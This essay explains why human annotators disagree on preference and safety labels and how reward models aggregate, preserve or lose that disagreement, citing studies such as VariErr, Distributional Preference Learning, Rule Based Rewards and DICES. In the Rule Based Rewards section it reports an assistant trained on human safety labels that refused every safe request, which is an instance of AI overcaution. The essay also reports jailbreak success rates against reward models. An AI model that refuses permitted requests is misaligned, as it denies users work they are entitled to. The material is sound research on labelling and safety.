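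The experiment also gives a reason to be careful about discarding unpopular labels. The researchers had answers from 100 crowdworkers for the same items, collected in an earlier project. Of the 100 labels in *VariErr* that the fewest crowdworkers had chosen, only 35 were errors, so deleting all 100 would have removed 65 valid labels. GPT-4, which read the explanations, did somewhat better, with 46 errors among its 100 most suspect labels. The best method based on the other annotators' judgments found 47.

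Chew and colleagues used the same data to ask whether annotators were aiming at one shared truth or at several individual ones. When they defined error as a departure from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. This is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. But when they defined error as a label that the same annotator later rejected, ambiguous items had lower odds of error than others (odds ratio 0.68). Annotators tended to stand by their answers on the items that divided the group, which is hard to explain if those answers were just mistakes.

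The researchers also tried to measure where the disagreement came from. They modelled the chance that one annotator would accept another's explanation, and divided the variation into four parts:

- **Who was judging (1.16).** Some annotators accepted explanations more readily than others.
- **Which item it was (0.94).** Some items produced more rejected explanations from everyone.
- **The pairing of writer and judge (0.23).** Some annotators were especially likely to accept, or to reject, a particular person's reasoning.
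- **Who had written the explanation (0.02).** This made almost no difference.

They conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a shared one, but the result of their own test is less clear. They had proposed that, with individual truths, the variation due to writers and pairings should be much larger than the variation due to items, and here it was much smaller. Most of the remaining variation came from differences in how readily people accepted explanations, which may reflect strictness rather than a different understanding of the text. Because there were only four annotators, and people judged their own explanations in some of the pairings, it seems safer to conclude that the task involves a mixture of the two kinds of truth.

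Collecting and judging reasons is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item for the group. Some developers use quicker checks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats the remaining disagreement as valid. Its example of valid disagreement is two raters who prefer the same response but label the rejected one differently, as "normal" and "bad". A check like this can quickly find careless labels, but it can't find a rater who consistently misreads a rule.

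For preference data, a developer could ask annotators for their reasons on a sample of the pairs they disagree about. If an annotator says "I chose B because A gives the wrong date," the developer can check the date. "I chose B because it's shorter" may be a good reason for a descriptive label, and another round of annotation won't show that it is wrong.

### Unclear criteria and overlapping evidence

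Sometimes annotators disagree because the categories are faulty. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check categories before the set of labels is final. The method separates criteria that people can't apply consistently from cases that fit several categories at once.

The researchers tested it on sentences from commercial documents. Experts wanted to sort each persuasive sentence into one of three categories: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. The experts split each category into three yes-or-no criteria, and the researchers had five language models apply all nine criteria to 4,699 sentences.

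To find unclear criteria, they took the sentences on which at least one model had answered yes and counted how often the five models split three-two. For "mandatory requirement", the models split this way on 38.2 per cent of the sentences and all answered yes on only 20.1 per cent. For "perceived quality", the figures were 23.3 and 44.9 per cent. Writers often signal quality with words such as "premium", but "mandatory" could mean that the law, a contract or the practical situation requires something. The experts hadn't specified which they meant, so each answer depended on the model's interpretation.

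The researchers found that of the 1,951 sentences that met any category's criteria, 870 (44.6 per cent) met criteria from more than one category. One example was a claim that a product runs ten times faster and feels intuitive. Two people can agree that this sentence is about both performance and good user experience and still choose different categories, because each is allowed to choose only one.

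Five procurement experts labelled a sample of the sentences as a check. They split most often between performance and user experience, where the models had also found the most overlap. This happened on 37.5 per cent of the sentences that met any criterion, compared with 16.5 and 14.9 per cent for the other two pairs.

The method is better at finding a troublesome boundary between categories than at predicting which sentences people will disagree about. In the sample, the models found evidence for both performance and user experience in 83.8 per cent of the sentences that met any criterion, more than twice the share on which the experts split. This is probably due in part to the threshold. A category counts as present if even one model marks one of its criteria as met, so a sentence can appear to fit both categories when two models simply disagree about it. Rair and colleagues report that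 the main patterns remained when they required more votes. However, they tested only one task, and models may share tendencies that people don't have.

The two problems need different remedies. If raters can't agree on whether a response is "concise", the developer should define the word more precisely, perhaps with examples of what does and doesn't count. This assumes she wants all raters to use the same meaning. In a descriptive project, she may have left the word open to interpretation on purpose.

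If raters agree that response A is more accurate and response B is more concise but disagree about which is better overall, a longer definition of "concise" won't resolve the disagreement. A prescriptive project needs a rule about which quality takes priority. A descriptive project should record the judgments on each quality and keep the split in overall preference, because it shows how people weigh accuracy against concision.

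Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of diverging pairs to underspecified prompts, which don't fit neatly into either group. If the developer told raters which interpretation of the PostgreSQL request to assume, they would agree more, but she might pick the wrong one. Keeping several labels would give her a rough idea of how many people favour each interpretation. She could also reward a response that asks the user what he meant.

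### How much disagreement better design can remove

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, warn against treating every disagreement as a valuable difference of perspective. They argue that labelling data always contains noise from inattention, fatigue and badly written instructions, and that established research methods can reduce it. They recommend training participants with practice questions, keeping tasks short and running a small pilot study. After the pilot, they say, the developer should ask whether clearer instructions would settle each disagreement or whether the question requires personal judgment.

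How much disagreement will remain depends on the task. On a scale borrowed from media research, counting how often a name appears in a document is at the objective end, and disagreement there is almost certainly error. Classifying images is in the middle, because some pictures are ambiguous even with good guidelines. Identifying sexist or political language is at the subjective end, where people draw on their own beliefs and the researcher should record how their answers vary.

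Other studies support the claim that design matters. Detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and the *VariErr* annotators withdrew many of their own explanations on a second look. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building large preference datasets, reports that clear annotation protocols, together with verified and well-structured data, substantially improved reward models on every benchmark tested. In early experiments, mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences led models to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format. However, a benchmark that counts one response in each pair as correct will tend to favour a model trained on consistent preferences, whether or not those preferences are widely shared.

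Kraus and Kroll's own case study gives less support to the idea that careful design removes most disagreement. They were choosing between two classifiers that block unsuitable questions to an assistant. On 7,795 questions from PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations, the classifiers agreed little better than chance (kappa of 0.09). One flagged 988 questions that the other let through. The researchers chose 50 of these and asked 80 people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Although the participants had definitions, an example and a practice question, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, agreement was still low (alpha of 0.21).

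This low figure shows that disagreement can remain high in a study that follows much of their advice, but it doesn't refute their argument. The questions were deliberately chosen from those on which the classifiers disagreed, and without an untrained comparison group, nobody can tell how low agreement would otherwise have been.

The study also has a problem that better agreement wouldn't have fixed. Most questions received answers leaning towards "yes", so Kraus and Kroll concluded that the stricter classifier better matched what users wanted. But they asked whether a question called for a value-based answer, not whether the assistant should refuse to answer it. Someone could easily think that a question about religion depends on personal values and still want the assistant to discuss it.

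Kraus and Kroll also do not recommend pursuing agreement at any cost. They retell the story of researchers whose rules for classifying violence on television were so rigid that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The people applying the rules agreed with each other on classifications that few viewers would have accepted.

A developer of an assistant could make the same mistake with response length, the most common cause of disagreement in the *Diverging Preferences* samples. If she told raters to choose the shorter response whenever both answered the question, most of their disagreements about length would disappear. She might have a good reason for the rule, such as the cost of generating long answers. But the rule wouldn't correct any errors, and users who wanted the 356-word answer about necklaces would still prefer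 it.

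## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Suppose a developer's users compare two notes to the neighbour who drums at midnight, and 60 per cent prefer the sarcastic note while 40 per cent prefer the polite one. The developer asks a large random sample of users which note they like better, keeps every answer, and trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the results. The model can learn this split accurately, but an assistant trained with it can still end up never writing the polite note.

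### Two responses

Let d be the sarcastic note's score minus the polite note's score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average loss per label is

loss = -0.6 × log(1 / (1 + exp(-d))) - 0.4 × log(1 / (1 + exp(d)))

Training changes d until the loss stops falling. The slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60 per cent. At that point

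exp(d) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so d = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

An assistant that simply maximises reward will write the sarcastic note every time, because any reward gap above zero is enough for it to choose that note. It would do the same whether 51 or 99 per cent of users preferred it.

The usual penalty for moving away from the assistant's starting point softens this result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty:

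new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(β × score)

A weaker penalty means a larger β. If the assistant starts out writing both notes equally often, its odds of writing the sarcastic note become 1.5 to the power β. It writes that one 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, 88 per cent when β is 5, and 98 per cent when β is 10.

Setting β to 1 would reproduce the users' split, but it wouldn't match notes to people. A randomly chosen user would get the note he prefers with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 if everyone got the sarcastic note. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes training assistants to reflect groups in proportion to their size. Over many requests, this would give the minority some of what it likes, but an assistant needs information about the user to do better than chance on any one request.

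The same mathematics works well in the prescriptive paradigm. Suppose the developer's written standard favours the polite note, and raters apply it correctly 80 per cent of the time. The polite note's reward is then higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln(4) ≈ 1.39. At 90 per cent accuracy, the difference would be about 2.20. Mistakes shrink the difference, but the correct note still gets the higher reward as long as raters are right more than half the time, so an assistant that maximises reward will write it.

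This depends on the errors being symmetric, meaning that raters are equally likely to go wrong whichever note is correct. If most raters miss the sarcasm, and 60 per cent choose the sarcastic note by mistake, the model would rank that note first with a gap of 0.41, as it did for the users' tastes.

### Three responses

With three responses, even the majority's choice can lose. Let A be the sarcastic note, B a polite note with a joke in it, and C a formal complaint. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank them A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The shares of users who prefer each note to the others are as follows:

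| Note | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sarcastic | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: polite with a joke | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: formal complaint | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats each of the others 60-40, but B has the highest average win rate. If the developer collects equal numbers of labels for each pair and fits a Bradley-Terry model, the scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58 per cent of users prefer B to A, but 60 per cent prefer A to B.

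More data would not correct this, because no set of three scores fits all three splits. If A scored 0.41 above both B and C, then B and C would be tied, but every user prefers B to C. Training minimizes the total loss across the three comparisons, and the unanimous preference for B over C raises B's score above A's.

Some people would welcome this outcome, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 per cent. Halpern and colleagues explain that ranking by average win rate favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and they cite the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. The training formula can't settle whether the majority's favourite ought to win, because that is a question about values.

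The ranking also depends on how the developer processes the labels before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with a majority verdict. With enough raters per pair, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under this rule, A comes first.

Small panels make the result less stable. A majority of five raters backs the more popular side of a 60/40 split about 68 per cent of the time. With panels of five, A has an average win rate of 0.68 and B has 0.66. With panels of three, A has 0.65 and B has 0.68. The developer could therefore change the top-ranked note by hiring two more raters per pair, although her users' preferences are the same.

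### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this pattern is general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input. The rater's mood is hidden context. So is her identity if the developer pools everyone's labels, and so is the instruction sheet she followed if the developer mixes labels from several projects.

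According to their theorem, a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give every response its own score. Real datasets often contain only one pair of responses to a prompt, so the model has to generalise from similar prompts. The theorem therefore describes what the training objective favours and won't predict every ranking in a finished model.

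Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers each high-income student's benefit by one point and raises each low-income student's by 20. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes, including it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 - 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80 per cent of users prefer responses without it, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

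The labels record which response each student preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could supply the missing information, but only if one person's 20 points meant the same as another's, which is a strong assumption. The researchers also warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous because a small group with very strong views could dominate.

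They found that ordinary noise is less of a problem. If hidden context disturbs people's judgments of every response in the same way, the model's ranking matches the average benefit. This condition holds for many kinds of carelessness, but not for the Pell Grant example, where income changes the value of one response much more than another.

The Borda count averages over alternatives, so the ranking depends on which responses raters compared. If the developer had never generated the formal complaint, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. If she had generated four nearly identical sarcastic notes, each would have had an average win rate of 0.54 and B would have had 0.52, so a sarcastic note would again have come first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer. The number of paraphrases in a dataset can change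 the ranking even though it is weak evidence of what people want.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone who likes A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. Paid crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but users might if their feedback trains an assistant they rely on.

### What a developer needs to keep the disagreement

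A developer who trains a single-score reward model on descriptive labels loses the diversity of opinion she collected them to record. At best, a split among raters appears as a smaller gap between two responses' scores than if the raters had agreed. With three or more responses, the scores may not reproduce even the split.

Other reward models can preserve more, but most of them need data that a plain list of chosen and rejected responses doesn't contain:

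| Method | What the model produces | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | A range of possible scores for each response | Comparisons, and ratings of individual responses to fix the scale |
| Several reward functions | A set of complete scoring systems | Evidence of how raters split, but no identities |
| Per-rater | A prediction for each rater | Rater identifiers and several labels from each person |
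| Jury learning | The predicted verdict of a chosen panel | Rater identifiers and background information |
| Personalised | A score for a particular user | That user's past choices or a profile |
| Group-weighted | A score that balances groups | Known or inferred groups, and a rule for weighing them |

Much of this information is easy to save during annotation but hard to reconstruct later, so *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends releasing each rater's labels separately. Other researchers can then use them to train distributional models or mixtures of reward models.

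### Distributions of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed using distributional models to detect hidden context. One version gives each response an average score and a standard deviation, the design Zhang and colleagues later used to find divisive pairs. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

They tested both versions on Anthropic's 2022 data, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also combined the two sets of labels without marking which was which, so the raters' instructions became hidden context. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. In the version with averages and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combination. The lower r² for the combined data indicated that context was missing.

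The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The distributional model with a fixed list of scores did worse, at 32.1 per cent, when responses were compared by their average predicted score. Comparing them by the bottom 1 per cent of their predicted scores reduced the figure to 13.4 per cent. With this second method, the model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, two points below the ordinary model's.

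So the distribution was useful only after the researchers chose a rule for acting on it. Their rule penalises any response that some raters might strongly dislike, which makes sense for dangerous requests. But if the same rule were applied to the notes for the drummer, it would tend to eliminate the sarcastic note, even if most users loved it.

Comparisons alone also leave the size of the disagreement undetermined. A model that gives the sarcastic note a lead of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference, predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose it. A lead of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10 gives the same prediction. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number never changes the predicted choices. (The r² figures survive this problem, because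 the multiplication cancels out of the ratio.)

Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose these thresholds lie at 0 and 1 on the score scale. If 84 per cent of judgments put a response above the lower threshold and 50 per cent put it above the higher one, its average score and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69 per cent put it above the lower threshold and the other figure stays at 50 per cent, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

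Fang and colleagues report that, on four datasets with divided preferences, the extra labels consistently improved both reward models and the assistants trained with those models. They also note that an earlier model that used averages and standard deviations had only matched Bradley-Terry. The extra labels came from other reward models and AI graders, which are cheap sources. But one grader's score doesn't show how people disagree, so a developer who wants to measure how users differ would still be wise to ask some of them.

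An average and a standard deviation describe a single cluster of opinion, but users who love sarcasm and users who hate it form two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict a distribution with several peaks. On datasets with repeated human labels, its predictions had several peaks more often when raters disagreed more.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward function with a set of them, which it learns without rater identities or predefined groups. For example, six of ten functions might favour the sarcastic note and the other four the polite one. The developer then trains a separate assistant on each function. This preserves sets of preferences that go together, but she has to pay for several assistants and decide which one each user gets.

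### Per-rater models and jury learning

If the developer knows who gave each label, she can predict individual raters' answers. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. One uses a shared language model with a separate output for each rater, which becomes unwieldy when thousands of people have each labelled a few items. The other represents each rater as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to predict the label from the embedding and the text. People with similar labelling habits get similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's labels to improve its predictions for another.

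*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings to let a developer choose whose opinions count. The developer might ask for a jury of six women and six men, with a certain number of Black or conservative members. The system draws real raters who fit the description from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new text, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result and how much the juries varied.

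The researchers trained the system on 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4, and the 17,280 raters had supplied information such as their gender, race and politics. On comments that no rater had labelled in training, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points. A standard model that made the same prediction for every rater was off by 0.90, and a version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals.

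The standard model also made larger errors for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62, respectively, for jury learning. A developer using the standard model would have predicted Black raters' views less accurately and might not have noticed.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the system's classifications, though the experiment did not establish that the new classifications were better.

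Jury learning predicts toxicity ratings, so using it to train an assistant would require a dataset in which each rater had judged many responses. A developer could use a jury to choose more carefully between the notes for the drummer, but everyone would still get the note the jury preferred, because a jury gives only one verdict.

### Personalised and group-weighted rewards

A personalised reward model scores a response for a particular user. If its input includes the fact that a user has enjoyed sarcastic birthday speeches, it can score the sarcastic note higher for him and the polite one higher for his sister. This is the only method in the table that could give both groups of users the note they prefer without training several assistants.

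Recent tests suggest that current reward models recognise individual preferences only moderately well. The best model on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) achieved 75.94 per cent accuracy. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained to judge personalised responses reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. These models were small, but leading AI graders did about as well. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, perhaps because they were judging responses meant for somebody else.

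The potential gain from personalisation is also uncertain. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess. Both methods measured the same users' preferences, so the difference suggests that at least one set of individual rankings is unreliable. Estimates based on one person's votes can be very noisy, and noise alone would make individuals' preferences look more different from the group's than they are.

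Group-weighted rewards are a compromise for developers who must give everyone the same response. *Hidden Consensus* names MaxMin-RLHF as one method with a group-aware objective. As its name suggests, it tries to maximise the reward of the group that fares worst. In the Pell Grant example, it would include the information, because low-income students lose 20 points without it and high-income students lose only one point with it. The method needs scores that are comparable between groups, and someone has to decide which groups count. *Hidden Consensus* also warns that an approach designed for diversity can still select one acceptable answer and discard the rest.

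Group labels may be a poor substitute for data about individuals. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which adding raters' demographic details improved predictions very little, and warn that models with little data about a group may reproduce stereotypes of it. Women will differ over the sarcastic note, so knowing only that a user is a woman may not help the model much.

### Which raters the models predict poorly

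People with unusual opinions would gain the most from a model of their own preferences, because a model of the average fits them worst. They also seem to be the hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual raters on 46 English datasets and found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others. On a 100-point scale, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 250 to the average squared error, enough to raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25.

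The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. This is surprising, since a model should learn more about someone from a hundred answers than from five. But the study compared different people and did not test the effect of removing some of one person's labels, so it doesn't show that extra labels are useless.

The result also does not establish that the algorithms are biased against minority opinions in particular. Careless raters and people giving non-attitudes tend to disagree with others and are hard to predict too, and only a retest would distinguish them from consistent dissenters. The datasets contained ratings of texts rather than comparisons of an assistant's responses, so the effect may be larger or smaller for preference labels.

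Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should work on guidelines that increase agreement among raters. This is sensible advice for a developer with a written standard, but in a descriptive project it could remove the differences the researcher wants to study.

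## Safety labels

A user asks an assistant which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The user might be a nursing student or someone in crisis, and the wording doesn't show which. Li and colleagues, who created the PluriHarms dataset, give this request as an example that divided their raters. A developer still has to decide how the assistant should respond, and developers usually handle such decisions by writing a policy and having raters or AI graders apply it.

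### Why developers write rules for safety

A refusal policy has to be predictable. Suppose 45 per cent of people think the assistant shouldn't answer the self-harm question, and the developer lets panels of five raters decide by majority. Two panels labelling nearly identical requests will reach opposite verdicts 48 per cent of the time, and the model will then train on contradictory labels.

A written rule also makes decisions easier to audit. When someone complains about an answer, the developer can check it against the policy and name any rule it broke. If the model learned from raters' opinions alone, the developer can only say that most raters would probably not have objected.

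Some errors are also far worse than others. Suppose a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, and p is the chance that answering would do harm. The expected loss is then 50p for answering and 1 - p for refusing, so the developer should refuse whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A majority vote won't reflect this threshold unless the raters happen to weigh the two errors as the developer does.

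Finally, legal duties don't depend on the rater. If the law forbids a company from producing a certain kind of image, the ban still applies even if four in five raters find a particular example harmless.

### Sparrow and Rule Based Rewards

DeepMind tried an early version of this approach with Sparrow, a chat assistant described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The researchers broke the broad goal of good behaviour into detailed rules and asked raters about each rule separately. They used the answers to train a second reward model to predict whether a response broke a given rule. Sparrow broke the rules 8 per cent of the time when people tried to make it do so, and cited evidence correctly for 78 per cent of factual questions. The researchers did not regard their rules as final, and called for experts and the public to help improve them.

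OpenAI later replaced most of the human labelling with an AI grader. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had seen raters rely on their own assumptions when instructions were vague, and wanted to avoid this. For self-harm requests, some raters in one experiment favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

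The method starts with a content policy that defines unsafe requests and a behaviour policy that sets out how the assistant should respond to each kind of request. The assistant should refuse some requests briefly, decline others with more care, and comply with the rest. If a user asks for self-harm methods, the ideal response acknowledges their emotional state but doesn't provide the methods.

The researchers then break the behaviour policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains judgmental language". The AI grader estimates the probability that each one is true of a response. During training, the assistant's reward is

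total reward = helpfulness score + w1 × φ1 + w2 × φ2 + ...

where each φ is a feature of the response, such as one of these probabilities, and each w is its weight. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model that has seen no safety data.

Suppose the weights are +1.5 for acknowledging the user's feelings, -2 for being judgmental and -4 for giving methods. A gentle refusal has a helpfulness score of 1, a 90 per cent probability of acknowledging feelings and a 10 per cent probability of being judgmental. Its total is 1 + 1.35 - 0.2 = 2.15. A response that lists methods has a helpfulness score of 3 and a 95 per cent probability of giving methods, so its total is 3 - 3.8 = -0.8. The helpfulness model alone would have scored the list higher.

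To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them using the policy. For each pair, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of worse response - reward of better response)

so it falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point. People had to label only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 94 per cent of propositions correctly, and the smallest only 44 per cent.

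The researchers compared three assistants and checked the responses themselves, without knowing which assistant had written each one:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

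The F1 score gives the first two columns equal weight, which is why the assistant with no safety data beats the one trained on human safety labels. Rule-based rewards gave the best balance by this measure. But if a developer considers an unsafe response ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the rule-based assistant has a weighted error of 10 × 2.7 + 3.0 = 30, and the human-labelled assistant does better with 15.

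The experiment also doesn't compare the two paradigms, because the human raters worked prescriptively too. They had detailed guidelines and several months' experience with similar prompts. Even so, the first assistant trained on their labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the comparisons for safe requests, which included too few refusals with low ratings, and fixed the data before the final comparison. So even when raters apply a policy correctly, a model can learn the wrong behaviour from their labels if the examples don't cover enough of the policy.

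### How developers state the standard now

Developers now publish some of their standards. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution as documents that define harmful output for human and AI annotators.

These documents are less precise than a checklist. Oesterling and colleagues quote a principle that asks for "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". They argue that clarifying it would require choosing whose understanding of those values to adopt. The OpenAI spec has more specific rules, but the self-harm question falls under two that can conflict, one on assuming good intentions and one on restricting risky information.

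Developers also use separate classifiers to screen requests and responses, and these classifiers apply safety standards in different ways. WildGuard was trained to label prompts safe or unsafe. ShieldGemma scores an image against several policies. DynaGuard, released in 2025, takes rules from its user, so a developer can change the standard by editing the rules instead of paying for new labels.

The developer then depends on how the classifier interprets her wording, and the AI graders that Zhang and colleagues tested often interpreted the OpenAI spec differently from one another.

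### How much perceived harm varies

Other researchers have asked people what they themselves consider harmful. The main datasets are DICES, from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, DIVE, from Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, and PluriHarms:

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations with a chatbot | 173 in the US and India | 60 to 70 |
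| DICES-350 | 350 conversations with a chatbot | 123 in the US, balanced by age and ethnicity | 123 |
| DIVE | 1,000 images with their prompts | 637 in 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity | About 32 |
| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 in the US | 100 |

In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters judged its last reply by answering questions about listed harms, such as hate and misinformation, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a verdict of unsafe. The task was therefore more structured than a pure opinion survey. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 unreliable raters from DICES-350, just over 60 per cent of the verdicts were safe, 33 per cent were unsafe and 6 per cent were unsure.

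Trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34 per cent of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe for 30 per cent, and the reverse was true for 4 per cent. The crowd's leniency is surprising, because computing a verdict from a checklist tends to produce more violations than asking for the verdict directly. The majority vote probably explains part of it, since a reply that 45 of 104 raters call unsafe still counts as safe.

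The 34 per cent is an error rate for the crowd only if the experts' standard is the target. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) defines the true severity of an item separately for each paradigm, so a rater's scores can track severity well by one definition and poorly by the other.

DIVE's raters scored images from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Their agreement was low, at 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately favoured images that had split earlier raters. Differences between large groups were modest. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest.

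Modest average differences between groups can still change the verdicts on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that panels of other raters would probably have passed, about 5 or 6 per cent of the 450 images in the bias category.

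Raters trained on a safety policy had already labelled the same images. They missed many cases of bias that the diverse raters flagged, as did the classifiers ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard. The experts in DICES were stricter than the crowd, but these trained raters were more lenient about bias, so a written policy isn't necessarily stricter than public opinion. The researchers did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the policy or the people applying it had caused the gap.

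PluriHarms compares how much ratings depend on the prompt and how much they depend on the rater. Li and colleagues took 64 per cent of their prompts from the middle of the range between benign and clearly harmful. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved child harm or crime, explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when they included combinations of traits.

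People seem to have fairly consistent views about harm that their demographic group doesn't reveal, so it doesn't follow that 93 per cent of their differences are random. GPT-4.1 predicted an individual's ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100 when given 100 of that person's other ratings, and about 25 points when given average ratings instead.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

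The answers also depend on whose harm the question is about. DIVE's raters said both how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, compared the average answers on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
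| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group thought the images would harm others more than themselves. The gap was smallest for Black raters, and smaller for women than for men. Wang and colleagues suspected that people were reacting to pictures of their own group, but removing the 350 sexual or gender-related images barely changed the gender difference. Removing images related to race and nationality didn't change the difference between White and non-White raters either.

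If raters had accurately guessed how people like the other participants would react, the two columns would have had about the same average. But averaged across the five ethnic groups, harm to self was 0.87 and harm to others was 1.17. The raters may have overestimated other people's sensitivity, or they may have been thinking of the people most likely to be hurt, since the word "others" doesn't specify whom to consider. In the toxicity data that Amin and colleagues analysed, people instead underestimated how many members of a named group would object.

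A developer can benefit from asking raters both whether content harms them and whether it harms others. Their answers about themselves could help her design a filter that users adjust to their own tolerance. Their answers about others are more relevant to a refusal policy, but they are predictions and might be wrong. If she asked only "Is this harmful?", she wouldn't know which kind of harm each rater had in mind.

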